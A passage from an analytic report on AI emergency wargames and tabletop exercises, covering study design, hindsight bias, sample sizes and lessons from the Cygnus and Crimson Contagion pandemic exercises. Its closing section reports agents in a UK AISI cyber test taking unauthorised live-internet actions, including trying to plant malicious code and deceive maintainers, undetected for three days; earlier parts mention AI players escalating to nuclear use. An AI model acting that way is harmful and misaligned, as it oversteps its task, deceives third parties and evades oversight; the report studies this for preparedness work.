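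In a survey experiment, respondents read slightly different versions of a short story and say what they would do. This is much easier to run with hundreds of people than a game, but respondents face almost no consequences, have no opponent and tend to describe how they would like to behave. A game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano falls between the two. More than 250 students, officials, military officers and company employees each received one of four briefing packs. The packs differed in whether the crisis involved a cyberattack and whether the player could respond with one. Recording each player's answer separately gives a much larger sample than recording one per team, but it is less realistic because real cabinets argue before they decide.

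For AI emergencies, it would make sense to run an open-ended game first, to find out which decisions cause trouble, and then a scripted experiment on one of them. The International Crisis War Game could be simple because its designers already knew their question. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative*, which has run that series, keeps the materials and data from its games in an open archive so that others can repeat or modify them. A government could build on this archive to test an AI playbook.

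### Analytic in name

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes games that organisers repeat many times to draw inferences, as well as the more familiar games for training people and exploring a new problem.

League and Dawson (2026), in the War on the Rocks online magazine article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reserve the word "analytic" for games designed like scientific experiments. They argue that most of the games they have reviewed that claim this label don't deserve it, because the organisers hadn't properly worked out whether their results could be due to chance, accounted for errors and biases, or run enough control games. This is two specialists' judgement of the games they happened to review, not a systematic count, but it fits the exercises on AI emergencies well.

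Players differ in background and in how they feel on the day, and the people who rule on moves differ too. League and Dawson think that controlling for these differences would take more games than even a well-funded programme could run with human players. They recommend using AI players to run hundreds of games, but warn that repetition can't remove a bias that a model has in every game.

League and Dawson's own trial is a good example of the problem. They ran a fictional border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players, and the two sides avoided war. Giving one side extra nuclear weapons didn't change that. When they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it escalated to nuclear use. This suggests the goal mattered, but they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because his players had set goals and chose from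 a menu of moves. League and Dawson admit they can't tell which difference explains the gap between their results and his.

A single exercise can still be useful. When a game is played only once or twice, Panda and Reddie find much of its value in how players reach their decisions. One exercise can reveal that nobody in the room knows who can order a shutdown, but finding out whether a new plan would fix that requires a comparison.

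### Measuring performance

The Taiwan experiment recorded what teams chose but didn't assess how good their choices were. There is no agreed right answer to how a government should respond after its weapon has killed foreign fishermen. An organiser testing a response plan can't skip that assessment as easily, because the fact that teams with the plan behaved differently is little reason to recommend it.

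*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) measured success by counting completed tasks. The study covered 76 people in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Most were university and vocational students, so the results may not apply to working officials. The Czech teams played four exercises during a course on incident response, and the Estonian teams played one at a cybersecurity event. Each exercise lasted about 90 minutes.

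The teams worked on a web platform that delivered injects, let them take simulated technical actions and carried emails from fictional colleagues. It recorded everything except what team members said to each other. Teams succeeded by reaching up to 18 milestones through tasks such as investigating a suspicious connection, advising a user whose computer had been attacked or writing a report.

Borchers and colleagues studied whether teams did better when their emails showed the kind of thinking a task required. To compare the two, they used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. They scored the mismatch as 0 if the emails were at the level the task required, 1 if they were one level away and 2 if they were further off. For example, a team would score 2 if its emails only passed on known facts when the task called for a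 judgement under uncertainty.

Each additional point of mismatch multiplied the odds of completing a milestone by 0.65 (95 percent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.90). For a team that would otherwise have a 70 percent chance, one more point would lower it to about 60 percent, or between 53 and 68 percent given the uncertainty. The effect is notable, but the measures of thinking accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in success. The researchers also gave the maximum mismatch to milestones without any emails, although many of these were simple jobs, such as blocking an internet address, that didn't need an email.

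A statistical model that used the text of the emails and the record of the teams' actions predicted success much better. Given one completed and one missed milestone, it would rank the completed one higher about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model could help an instructor notice a struggling team early, but the study is correlational, so it doesn't show what would make the team better. Strong teams may write clearer emails and complete more tasks because they know more, and Borchers and colleagues had no comparison group that received, for example, training in how to write to colleagues during an incident.

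Organisers of AI exercises could borrow the milestones and record whether and when a team asks the developer for the model's logs, finds the person who can order a shutdown, warns other users of the same model and checks that the system is safe before restarting it. An observer with a list and a clock could do this without a special platform, though ideally the observer wouldn't know which teams have the playbook. Judging the quality of a decision is harder. Three people independently rated the Czech and Estonian emails using a written guide, and they agreed only moderately well until they discussed their differences.

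Milestones also reward teams for doing what the designers expected. If the list comes from the playbook, teams that have read the playbook will score higher even when its advice is bad. A fairer list would come from people who didn't write the playbook, and would include the results the playbook is supposed to achieve, such as how many hospitals in the scenario still have working computers at the end.

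## Whether knowing where a scenario leads changes how hard it seems

Milestones measure how well a team manages a crisis, but many AI exercises mainly report how hard the players found it. Many players in Robot Insurgency, for example, thought a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop. Such judgements may depend partly on foreknowledge, which is what players know or guess, before they have to decide, about how the scenario will unfold.

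Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this effect in AI or other emergency exercises, but psychologists have studied closely related effects for fifty years. Their results suggest that players who expect a disaster will find the crisis easier to recognise and may find it harder to stop. An organiser who asks only "How difficult was this?" could miss both differences.

### How players find out

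Organisers sometimes reveal where a scenario leads in the background reading. Before its 2025 simulation, the Institute for Security and Technology took participants through its own research on AI risks, including AI system failures. When participants then received ambiguous intelligence, loss of control was probably one of the first explanations they thought of. In a real week of confusing reports, it might have been the fourth or fifth.

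Players can learn as much about a scenario from the invitation as from the reading, since a title like "Day After AGI" gives away the subject. A guest of the AI Futures Project can guess that the AI will cause trouble, and may have read both endings of *AI 2027*. Adler explains that one goes terribly for humanity and the other doesn't, and that the game lets players reach different endings. Readers therefore arrive with a good idea of the range of outcomes, but without knowing how their own game will end.

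RAND has run hundreds of its games, so repeat players are a practical problem. Somebody who has already played the same scenario knows what happens in turn 2. Smith and colleagues describe turn 2 as usually making things worse, so even somebody who has only played a different scenario can expect that. Experience can also make players less engaged. In *How does moulage contribute to medical students' perceived engagement in simulation?*, a study of realistic fake injuries, students said that unconvincing simulations had made them believe less in later ones. A returning player who calls a crisis easy may remember the plot or may have stopped taking the exercise seriously.

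A player can also make a decision without knowing the ending, then rate its difficulty after learning it. Knowing the ending can change how hard the player says the decision was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning it. RAND's format is open to this bias because players look back on turn 1 only after turn 2. Organisers can easily address this by handing out a rating form before turn 2 starts.

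### What the Robot Insurgency players saw

In RAND's summary of the scenario, players learn in turn 2 that AI agents carried out the attack, but in the table that summarises turn 1, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents". If the players read those words in turn 1, they knew a week early that AI agents were responsible.

Players probably weren't told in turn 1 who was responsible, at least not as fact. Smith and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that the exercise gave players no information about this in that turn. The table may reflect what its writers knew when they wrote it.

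But one of the prepared courses of action may have been a shutdown in case AI agents were involved. That would be a strong hint, because players could reasonably assume that the designers wouldn't write an option for a threat that wasn't in the scenario. The report also describes turn 2 as bringing "confirmation" that AI agents were behind the attack, which suggests that players already suspected them. Players did discuss a rogue AI as a possible attacker, though the name of the event alone may have given them the idea.

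RAND could settle this by publishing the turn 1 slides. Until then, the players' argument over attribution shows that they found it hard to choose among suspects they had already thought of. It is much weaker evidence on whether officials would think of an AI system as a suspect at all.

### Easier to notice, harder to stop

Suppose delivery robots fail in several countries on the same morning. A player who knows that AI agents are responsible will see this as an obvious warning. Anyone else could explain it about equally well as a foreign attack, the work of a criminal gang or a bad software update. Knowing the ending rules out these other explanations, so detection should seem easier.

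The response may seem harder to players who know where the scenario leads. A player who expects the AI to spread whatever happens has little reason to think that isolating one data centre will help. Part of this pessimism comes from the exercise format rather than from AI. Experienced players know that a scripted second turn will arrive even if their plan was excellent, so they may be predicting what the designer will do.

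Organisers should therefore ask about each task separately, for example on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very hard):

| Task | Question for the players | Likely effect of expecting a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | How hard was it to tell that an AI system was responsible? | Seems easier, because other explanations drop out |
| Deciding | How hard was it to choose what to do? | Could go either way: fewer suspects to weigh, but every option may look inadequate |
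| Containing | How hard would it be to stop the harm from spreading? | Seems harder, because the player expects containment to fail |

If foreknowledge lowers the average difficulty rating for detection from 5 to 4 and raises the rating for containment from 5 to 6, the average of the two stays at 5. An organiser who asked only one question about difficulty might see no change and conclude that it was safe to send out the plot in advance. A government that relied on these players could then spend too little on detection and might give up on containment measures that could have worked.

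How hard containment should seem to players depends on which ending they expect. If they know that a shutdown succeeds in turn 2, ordering one should seem easier. In most published AI scenarios, however, the situation gets worse, so players are more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

### What psychologists have measured

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic hindsight experiments in 1975. In one, people read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told how the war ended gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent on the same evidence. A false ending had a similar effect. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome about 38 percent, compared with about 21 percent among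 those who weren't told the ending.

Fischhoff also asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They couldn't do it reliably, and they also overestimated what other people had known. Players may therefore struggle to comply when a facilitator tells them to "forget about turn 2 for a moment". *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) summarises later work in which people misremembered their own predictions and falsely believed they had foreseen what happened.

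Two reviews estimated the usual size of the effect. In 1991 Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined more than 120 studies and found a correlation of only about 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. Guilbault and colleagues reviewed 95 studies in 2004 and put the effect at 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, about 65 percent of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. The effect is moderate and wouldn't make a hard crisis seem trivial. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that its size also differs between general-knowledge questions, real events and written case histories. A tabletop exercise is closest to a case history, except that the players have to act in it.

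Hindsight doesn't always make an outcome look more foreseeable. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* compared people's answers before and after they learned an outcome. Their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it had been fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points, but their memories of what they had originally expected moved 7.2 points towards what happened. The same people looked less biased than expected on two measures and clearly biased on a third, which is another reason not to rely on a single question.

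Knowing the outcome can also change how confident people remember having been. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people said how confident they were before a task and recalled that confidence afterwards. Their recollections shifted towards their actual performance by 0.36 standard deviations. After an exercise, officials may therefore misremember how sure they were of the plan, recalling more confidence if their team contained the fictional AI and less if it failed.

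The last question in a session can affect people's judgments weeks later. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, some participants ended the main session by judging an outcome's likelihood with the result in mind, while others ended by judging it as if they didn't know the result. Two weeks later, everybody judged it as if they didn't know. The first group gave the true outcome a 63 percent probability, and the second gave it 54 percent. Two weeks is about the gap between a hot debrief and a cold one. A facilitator who wants useful answers at the cold debrief should probably ask "Were we right?" earlier in the first session and end by asking players what they could have known in turn 1.

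Asking "Were we right?" raises a related problem, outcome bias. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes outcome bias, which changes how good a decision seems to have been, from hindsight bias, which changes how likely an outcome seems to have been. People rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. In Robot Insurgency, a player who wanted to confront China in turn 1 may look foolish in turn 2, even though the choice might have been reasonable given the evidence available in turn 1.

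### Designers know too much

The people who write a scenario know how it ends, so they can't easily judge how hard the clues are. Economists call this the curse of knowledge. In 1989 Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber gave one group of people information about companies and asked them to forecast the companies' earnings. Other people, who knew the actual earnings, had to predict the first group's forecasts. Their predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they would have earned more money by ignoring what they knew. Trading in a market reduced the error by about half.

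The following year, Elizabeth Newton, a Stanford student, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table and guess whether a listener would recognise it. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but the listeners identified only three songs out of 120.

A designer who plants a clue about AI agents in the turn 1 briefing already knows what it means, so the clue can seem more obvious to them than it is. If the players miss it, the designer may decide that they are bad at detection when the clue was too faint for anyone to notice. Organisers can check by giving the briefing to a few people who have never seen the plot and asking what they think is happening. Five colleagues and half an hour would be enough to catch a serious mistake.

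### Putting a known ending to work

Backcasting deliberately uses a known ending. In the best-known study behind such methods, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) asked people to explain events that were either in the future or in the past, and either certain or merely possible. People gave longer and more specific explanations when the event was certain, but whether it was in the future or the past made little difference.

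Mitchell and colleagues analysed the explanations people gave, but not whether they were correct. Their study therefore doesn't support the 30 percent improvement in identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes that business writers often report. In an AI exercise, planners can apply the finding by saying "the agents got out" instead of "the agents might get out", which produces a longer list of ideas for them to check.

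Imagining failure also lowers confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some used a "premortem", in which they assumed that the plan had failed and explained why. They lost more confidence in it than people who used other methods of criticism, such as listing pros and cons. This is the closest experimental support for the idea that expecting disaster makes a response seem harder, but it doesn't show that the loss of confidence was justified. Organisers who want both a backcast and a difficulty rating should collect the rating first.

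### From one person to a committee

Most of these experiments tested people one at a time, many of them students with nothing at stake. A group of officials could respond differently.

A player who knows how the scenario ends can influence everyone in a meeting, whereas in a questionnaire they would affect only their own answers. If that player asks in the first five minutes whether AI agents might be responsible, the rest of the group then has the idea too. Three informed players among 12 might therefore change the result nearly as much as 12 would. The organisers would probably never find out, because the question looks like good judgement.

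A group also contains people who disagree, which should help reduce hindsight bias. Motavalli and Nestel (2016) reviewed this bias in medical simulations in *Complexity in simulation-based education* and found consistent experimental support for only one remedy, explaining how the same events could have led to a different outcome. A sceptical Treasury official may do this without being asked. But Bukszar and Connolly (1988) found that business students who discussed a case in groups were still biased by knowing how it ended, so discussion alone isn't a reliable remedy.

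The 1991 review found a smaller hindsight effect among people who were familiar with the task. Career officials know how a crisis meeting works, but very few have handled an AI emergency, so their experience may reduce this effect when they judge the diplomacy but not the AI.

The laboratory results therefore support the direction of the prediction about detection reasonably well, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be in a cabinet meeting. The participants also knew the outcome for certain, whereas someone who has only seen the title of an exercise is guessing. It is sensible to infer that an outcome that seemed likely would also seem easy to spot, but most of the experiments measured only how likely it seemed.

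### The closest tests so far

The best direct evidence comes from aviation. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours in a moving simulator. The pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls, in which the wings lose lift. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once knowing that something would cause a stall after about three minutes and once believing that the task was to judge an illusion about the aircraft's movement. Half the pilots met the surprise stall first.

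The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. They also rated that stall as more mentally demanding but not more stressful, perhaps because a simulator is safe. Landman and colleagues think a surprised pilot first has to abandon a mistaken idea of what is happening, which takes effort at the worst moment. They also cite earlier work in which pilots responded more slowly to unexpected events.

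This result seems to contradict the prediction that foreknowledge makes a response look harder, probably because the pilots had a procedure that worked. Someone who expects a stall knows to push the nose down, but someone who expects a rogue AI has no equivalent procedure and so just has more time to worry. If so, an experiment should find that foreknowledge makes containment seem easier for teams with a good playbook and harder for teams without one.

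Some of the pilots' difficulty may have come from distraction. As the surprise stall began, the researchers asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle, so that they would look away from their instruments. The study also tested one person at the controls in an emergency that lasted seconds, whereas a cabinet debates as a group for hours.

Other exercises provide related evidence but don't answer the question. *Cross-border simulation training for German and Polish emergency medical teams is feasible* measured "perceived difficulty" before and after the training, but did not vary what participants knew in advance. The average score rose from 3.2 to 3.7, but 13 people answered the first survey and only five the second. The category also combined the length of the training with how well people could follow the scenario and communicate, so a higher score may partly mean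 that they found it easier.

Participants' remarks offer weak evidence that knowing where a scenario leads makes it seem easier. *From Paper to Platform* (2024) reports a survey of 36 trainees after a cybersecurity tabletop, 35 of whom called the scenario realistic. One trainee said, "At the beginning, we were quite lost", and described a big difference between receiving a specified task and having to work everything out alone. An organiser who tells participants in advance what will happen removes that difficulty. But the trainee had no briefed group for comparison, and may have been as unsure about the task as about the incident.

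*AgentBnB* (2025), which presents an AI-supported cybersecurity exercise, argues that predictable scripts reduce realism and the sense of urgency. This is plausible, but it is a criticism of the usual format, not a measurement of what players felt.

The research gap is unsurprising, because few people study tabletop exercises this closely. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), a literature review, found only three papers on assessing participants and six on evaluating the exercise itself. Motavalli and Nestel searched six research databases in September 2014 and found no article dedicated to hindsight bias in simulation training. The published summary of RAND's European exercises includes neither difficulty ratings nor what the officials had expected.

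### What to tell players beforehand

*Test your scenario* (2026) is a guide from Australia's National AI Centre to hour-long exercises for businesses and other organisations. It recommends that participants first see the scenario on the day, to simulate real conditions, and that only the facilitator have the injects. Participants do receive the centre's list of essential AI practices in advance, so that everyone starts with the same basic knowledge.

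The distinction between background and plot is good, but participants can still learn a little of the plot beforehand. The guide is public and summarises each scenario in a sentence, such as a chatbot that begins to mislead customers. It also recommends three to five participants, including the facilitator, so in the smallest group a third of the people have read the injects. This hardly matters here because the centre describes the sessions as learning rather than assessment. It would matter if somebody used the same format to measure how quickly a team notices a fault.

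One of the Australian scenarios also produces outcome bias, almost by design. An organisation uses AI to write a grant application and wins the grant, but the application contains inaccurate citations. The National AI Centre warns facilitators that participants may play down the problem because the outcome was good. Designers of emergency exercises could borrow this idea by letting a reckless decision turn out well by luck, to see whether players still recognise that the decision was reckless.

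The argument for telling people more is strongest for novices, and it supports telling them more than the role training that the Cabinet Office recommends would cover. An official who has never heard of model weights will find any AI crisis hard, and their difficulty rating would reflect unfamiliar vocabulary more than the state of the country's defences.

Some organisers withhold guidance. In the cybersecurity exercises in *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (2026), teams received one line of context, for example that their organisation was under attack by phishing emails, and then started in the middle of the incident. They did get a short tutorial on the software first. Explaining the software but not the incident seems right, since struggling with the software teaches teams nothing about incident response.

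In *Enablers of the successful implementation of simulation exercises*, a nursing teacher said that students became more stressed when they received more advanced information before a scenario. The teacher asks students to share what they already know, to strengthen their belief that they can cope. This is one teacher's observation, but the method would be easy to try with ministers. Before the exercise starts, each player could say what their department could do in an AI emergency.

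A fair briefing for an AI exercise might explain who has which legal powers, what a developer's logs contain and how an AI agent could copy itself. It could then describe five or six possible incidents in equal detail, including a foreign attack, an ordinary software bug and a false alarm. Novices would learn about the technology without learning which incident they were about to face. Organisers could go further and advertise the event as a general cybersecurity exercise, which would test whether anyone thinks of an AI system unprompted. They would have to tell participants the truth afterwards, and senior officials may resent being misled a second time.

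For the debrief, Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing before the important outcome, or ending some scenarios before anything goes badly wrong. In their example, a simulated patient has a cardiac arrest. Everyone then agrees that the students should have called for help sooner, although the patient had only felt sick and dizzy at first and the same treatment might have worked. Players in an AI exercise could similarly conclude that they should have cut off the data centre on the first morning.

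To counter hindsight bias, the facilitator can ask players how the same evidence might have led to a different ending, such as a faulty software update. Two or three alternatives are enough, because players who struggle to think of more may take the difficulty as a sign that the real ending was inevitable. Just warning players about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it.

### The missing experiment

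In the basic design, organisers run the same AI scenario many times and randomly choose half of the sessions to learn the ending just before play begins. The other sessions, the comparison group, get a briefing that leaves the ending out. All players rate how hard detection, decision and containment seem at the end of turn 1, before anyone sees turn 2.

Players should also write down what they think will happen next and how sure they are. Landman and colleagues similarly asked pilots whether they had expected trouble. This check matters more in an exercise about AGI, because many players who haven't been told where the scenario leads will guess. If half of them correctly guess that AI agents are responsible, and a confident guess has the same effect as a briefing, the measured difference between the informed and uninformed groups will be only half the true difference.

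Shenk and colleagues' report on Viral Uplift gives a realistic size for such a study: 119 people in ten sessions. The other figures below are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has published them for these games. Suppose ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the similarity between people in the same session (ρ in the formula for related observations) is 0.2. Some similarity is likely because participants have spent the session listening to one another.

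With about 11.9 people per session, the "design effect", which is the denominator of that formula, is

1 + (11.9 − 1) × 0.2 ≈ 3.2

The 119 people are therefore worth about 119 / 3.2 ≈ 37 independent ones, or between 18 and 19 on each side. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the true difference has to be at least about

2.8 × 1.2 × √(2 / 18.7) ≈ 1.1 points

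The 2.8 combines the threshold with the 80 percent chance. A stricter calculation that accounts for having only five sessions on each side gives about 1.25 points.

If foreknowledge changes ratings by as much as hindsight changes judgements in the 2004 review, the difference will be about 0.47 points (0.39 × 1.2). Ten sessions would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it. A finding of "no effect" would therefore be very weak evidence that foreknowledge doesn't matter, and organisers might wrongly take it as a reason to send everyone the plot.

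Adding people to each session wouldn't help much. With a similarity of 0.2, even a very large session gives no more information than five independent people, so ten sessions give no more than 50 would. On the same assumptions, about 55 sessions with some 660 people in total would detect a difference of 0.47 points four times out of five. Most organisers couldn't run that many, but RAND could have built the comparison into its normal programme.

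The effect of rating difficulty after learning the ending is much easier to study, because it doesn't require separate sessions. Organisers can randomly choose half of the players in each room to rate turn 1 before turn 2 begins, and ask the rest to rate it at the end. Both halves have heard the same discussion, so differences between sessions largely cancel out. With the same 119 people, this design could detect a difference of about 0.55 points, half the smallest difference the other design could detect.

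Decisions are harder to compare than ratings, because each committee makes only one recommendation. With five sessions on each side, a difference in shutdown orders would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance if all five groups on one side ordered a shutdown and only one did on the other, but not if the split were four to one. It would be better to record how many minutes each group takes to raise the possibility of a rogue AI and to order its first containment measure. If briefed groups identify the AI sooner but wait longer to act, both halves of the prediction would have some support.

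A more ambitious version would tell some groups a false ending, for example that China carried out the attack. Fischhoff's readers believed false endings about as readily as true ones, so these groups might find detection easy but reach the wrong conclusion. The organisers could then see how much evidence a confident committee needs before it changes its mind.

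## How exercise findings compared with later real crises

Difficulty ratings show how hard participants found a fictional crisis. A stricter test is whether the same things go wrong in a real one. AI emergencies have so far been too few and too small for a good comparison, but Britain and the United States both ran large pandemic exercises in the few years before Covid-19. A British public inquiry has since questioned officials under oath about what their government did with the results.

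### Exercise Cygnus

From 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people in the UK responded to a fictional flu pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the health service, the devolved administrations, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the organisers' account, the exercise began in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. In the scenario, the virus would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

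Participants in Cygnus had to do more than they would in a tabletop exercise. They worked from their usual offices as far as possible, phoned and emailed one another, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the UK government's crisis centre. Ministers attended, and the health secretary chaired one of the meetings.

Public Health England concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Some organisations came to the exercise without plans, or with plans so new that nobody had trained to use them. Others relied on what their staff remembered of swine flu in 2009. Local responders doubted that social care could take all the patients hospitals planned to send there. Players also discussed mass burials and rationing treatment with almost no evidence about how the public would react.

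Hallett (2024) writes in *Module 1 report*, the first from the Covid-19 inquiry she chairs, that ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017 but nobody at the meeting mentioned its main conclusion. They agreed to consider three things: encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and more radical ways to control transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but its work plan left out all three.

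The board finished a draft bill and some work on managing excess deaths. It then didn't meet from November 2018 to November 2019, while officials prepared for a no-deal Brexit. Hallett doesn't accept this as a full explanation for the delay, because the board was going to miss its 2018 deadline anyway. Two former ministers told her that the Brexit work had also helped, since it brought in about 15,000 extra staff. In June 2020, with the pandemic well under way, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

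The government's account was more positive. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) states that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and "taken forward" action on each. Both accounts can be true, because officials can take an action forward without finishing it. A government analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) notes that the lessons and the board's work programme didn't match one for one. That made it easy to report progress on the programme without completing any particular lesson. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him.

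When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its 2011 flu strategy and had to build mass testing and contact tracing from scratch. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid by the end of 2023. The inquiry's second report found that the failure to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

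Cygnus couldn't have revealed all of this, because its players joined the scenario in week seven and never had to try to stop the virus early. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Another exercise, Alice, dealt with a dangerous new infection, but nobody in the health department considered the two exercises together and asked how to stop a new disease that could spread as widely as flu.

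### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a flu exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two tabletops and a seminar earlier that year. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists fall ill with a new bird flu in China and carry it home on their flights. Participants joined the scenario 47 days after doctors identified the first American case, in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states, 87 hospitals, more than 100 private health organisations and the White House National Security Council.

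The most basic problem was that federal plans put HHS in charge, but it had no authority to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay for their help. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or medicines, and other countries would be trying to buy the same supplies. States didn't know how to request supplies from Washington. Players were unsure whether the Stafford Act, which releases federal disaster funds, applied to a pandemic.

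The government had very little time to act on these warnings. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* is dated October 2019, and the official in charge signed the covering letter for the final version on 9 December. Doctors in Wuhan detected the first cluster of Covid-19 cases later that month. Nobody could have built a mask industry in those weeks, but the government could have decided who would be in charge. HuffPost, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons.

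In March 2020 the president did use the Stafford Act, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over the lead from HHS. Officials changed the chain of command in the middle of the response, after an exercise had shown them that the existing one was confused. American hospitals ran short of masks, as the players had expected. But one of the worst early failures was a faulty test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which kept officials from seeing how far the virus had spread in February. The players couldn't have discovered that problem because their exercise started on day 47 and gave them a map of the outbreak.

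### Missed, ignored or aimed at the wrong threat

These exercises went wrong in different ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exercise missed the problem | Players never tried to stop the virus early | Players began with the outbreak already mapped | Start some exercises before anyone knows there is an emergency |
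| Players found the problem and nobody fixed it in time | Too little capacity in social care | HHS lacked the power and money to lead; masks were scarce | Publish an action plan with names and deadlines |
| The plan was for the wrong threat | The only national strategy was for flu | Players could use a stockpiled flu vaccine as a first dose | Plan for the jobs that any outbreak creates |

Hallett believes the UK would have been far better prepared if it had implemented the lessons of its past exercises. This is convincing for social care and protective equipment, which matter whatever the virus is. It is less convincing for testing and tracing, because Britain could have implemented all 22 Cygnus lessons and had a better flu plan, but still had no way to test millions of people.

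It isn't always clear whether a problem was missed or ignored. Ministers raised the idea of people staying at home in February 2017, and then officials dropped it from the work plan. Three years later the government ordered a lockdown that Hallett calls "hitherto unimaginable". The 2017 idea was a mild version of that lockdown, but no one had worked out what it would involve.

AI exercises have some of the same weaknesses. RAND's players also start late, once the crisis meeting is under way. If governments learn from these games mainly how to fight a rogue AI that spreads through robots, their plans could be too focused on that one scenario, as pandemic plans were on flu.

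To stop governments from ignoring what they learn, Hallett recommends publishing a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. She also wants outside experts to challenge the design of pandemic exercises. The UK has since held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise. The government used the initial findings in a strategy it published in March 2026, but the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) gives winter 2026 as the target for the full report, at least eight months later.

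### An incident at the government's own testing institute

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of their research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, explains that AI agents had been attempting a cybersecurity challenge during a routine test, and that some had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

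AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

These figures are weak evidence of how often the public versions of the models would behave this way, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of the developers' safety filters. AISI also doesn't yet know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or whether they believed it was all part of the test.

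The team began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July and continued for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

Before publishing its statement, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, about the incident. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It is investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In the statement, AISI doesn't mention when ministers heard about the incident. That timing would be useful to know when planning for a worse incident.

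AISI says it is tightening control of internet access, which staff will now have to justify for each test. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and will design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its task. In September AISI reported that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took unauthorised actions of this kind in simulations more often than its predecessors. AISI can therefore measure the behaviour behind the accident, which the readiness board did not manage to do for most of the Cygnus lessons. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, then issued advice on managing the risks of AI agents, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*.

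Some of this fits what researchers and players had expected. Somani and colleagues warned in 2025 that detection was weak, and detection failed here for three days. Attribution and shutdown, which took up much of the discussion in RAND's games, were easy for AISI because it knew which models it was running and controlled the machines. The maintainer had a much harder job, because the only evidence was a suspicious contribution from what looked like another person.

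The source of the incident was a surprise, since no published AI exercise appears to have featured an incident that began with a government's own testers. Officials in the FlowGPT exercises, which AISI helped to organise, saw government testing as part of the solution.

### The autumn attacks

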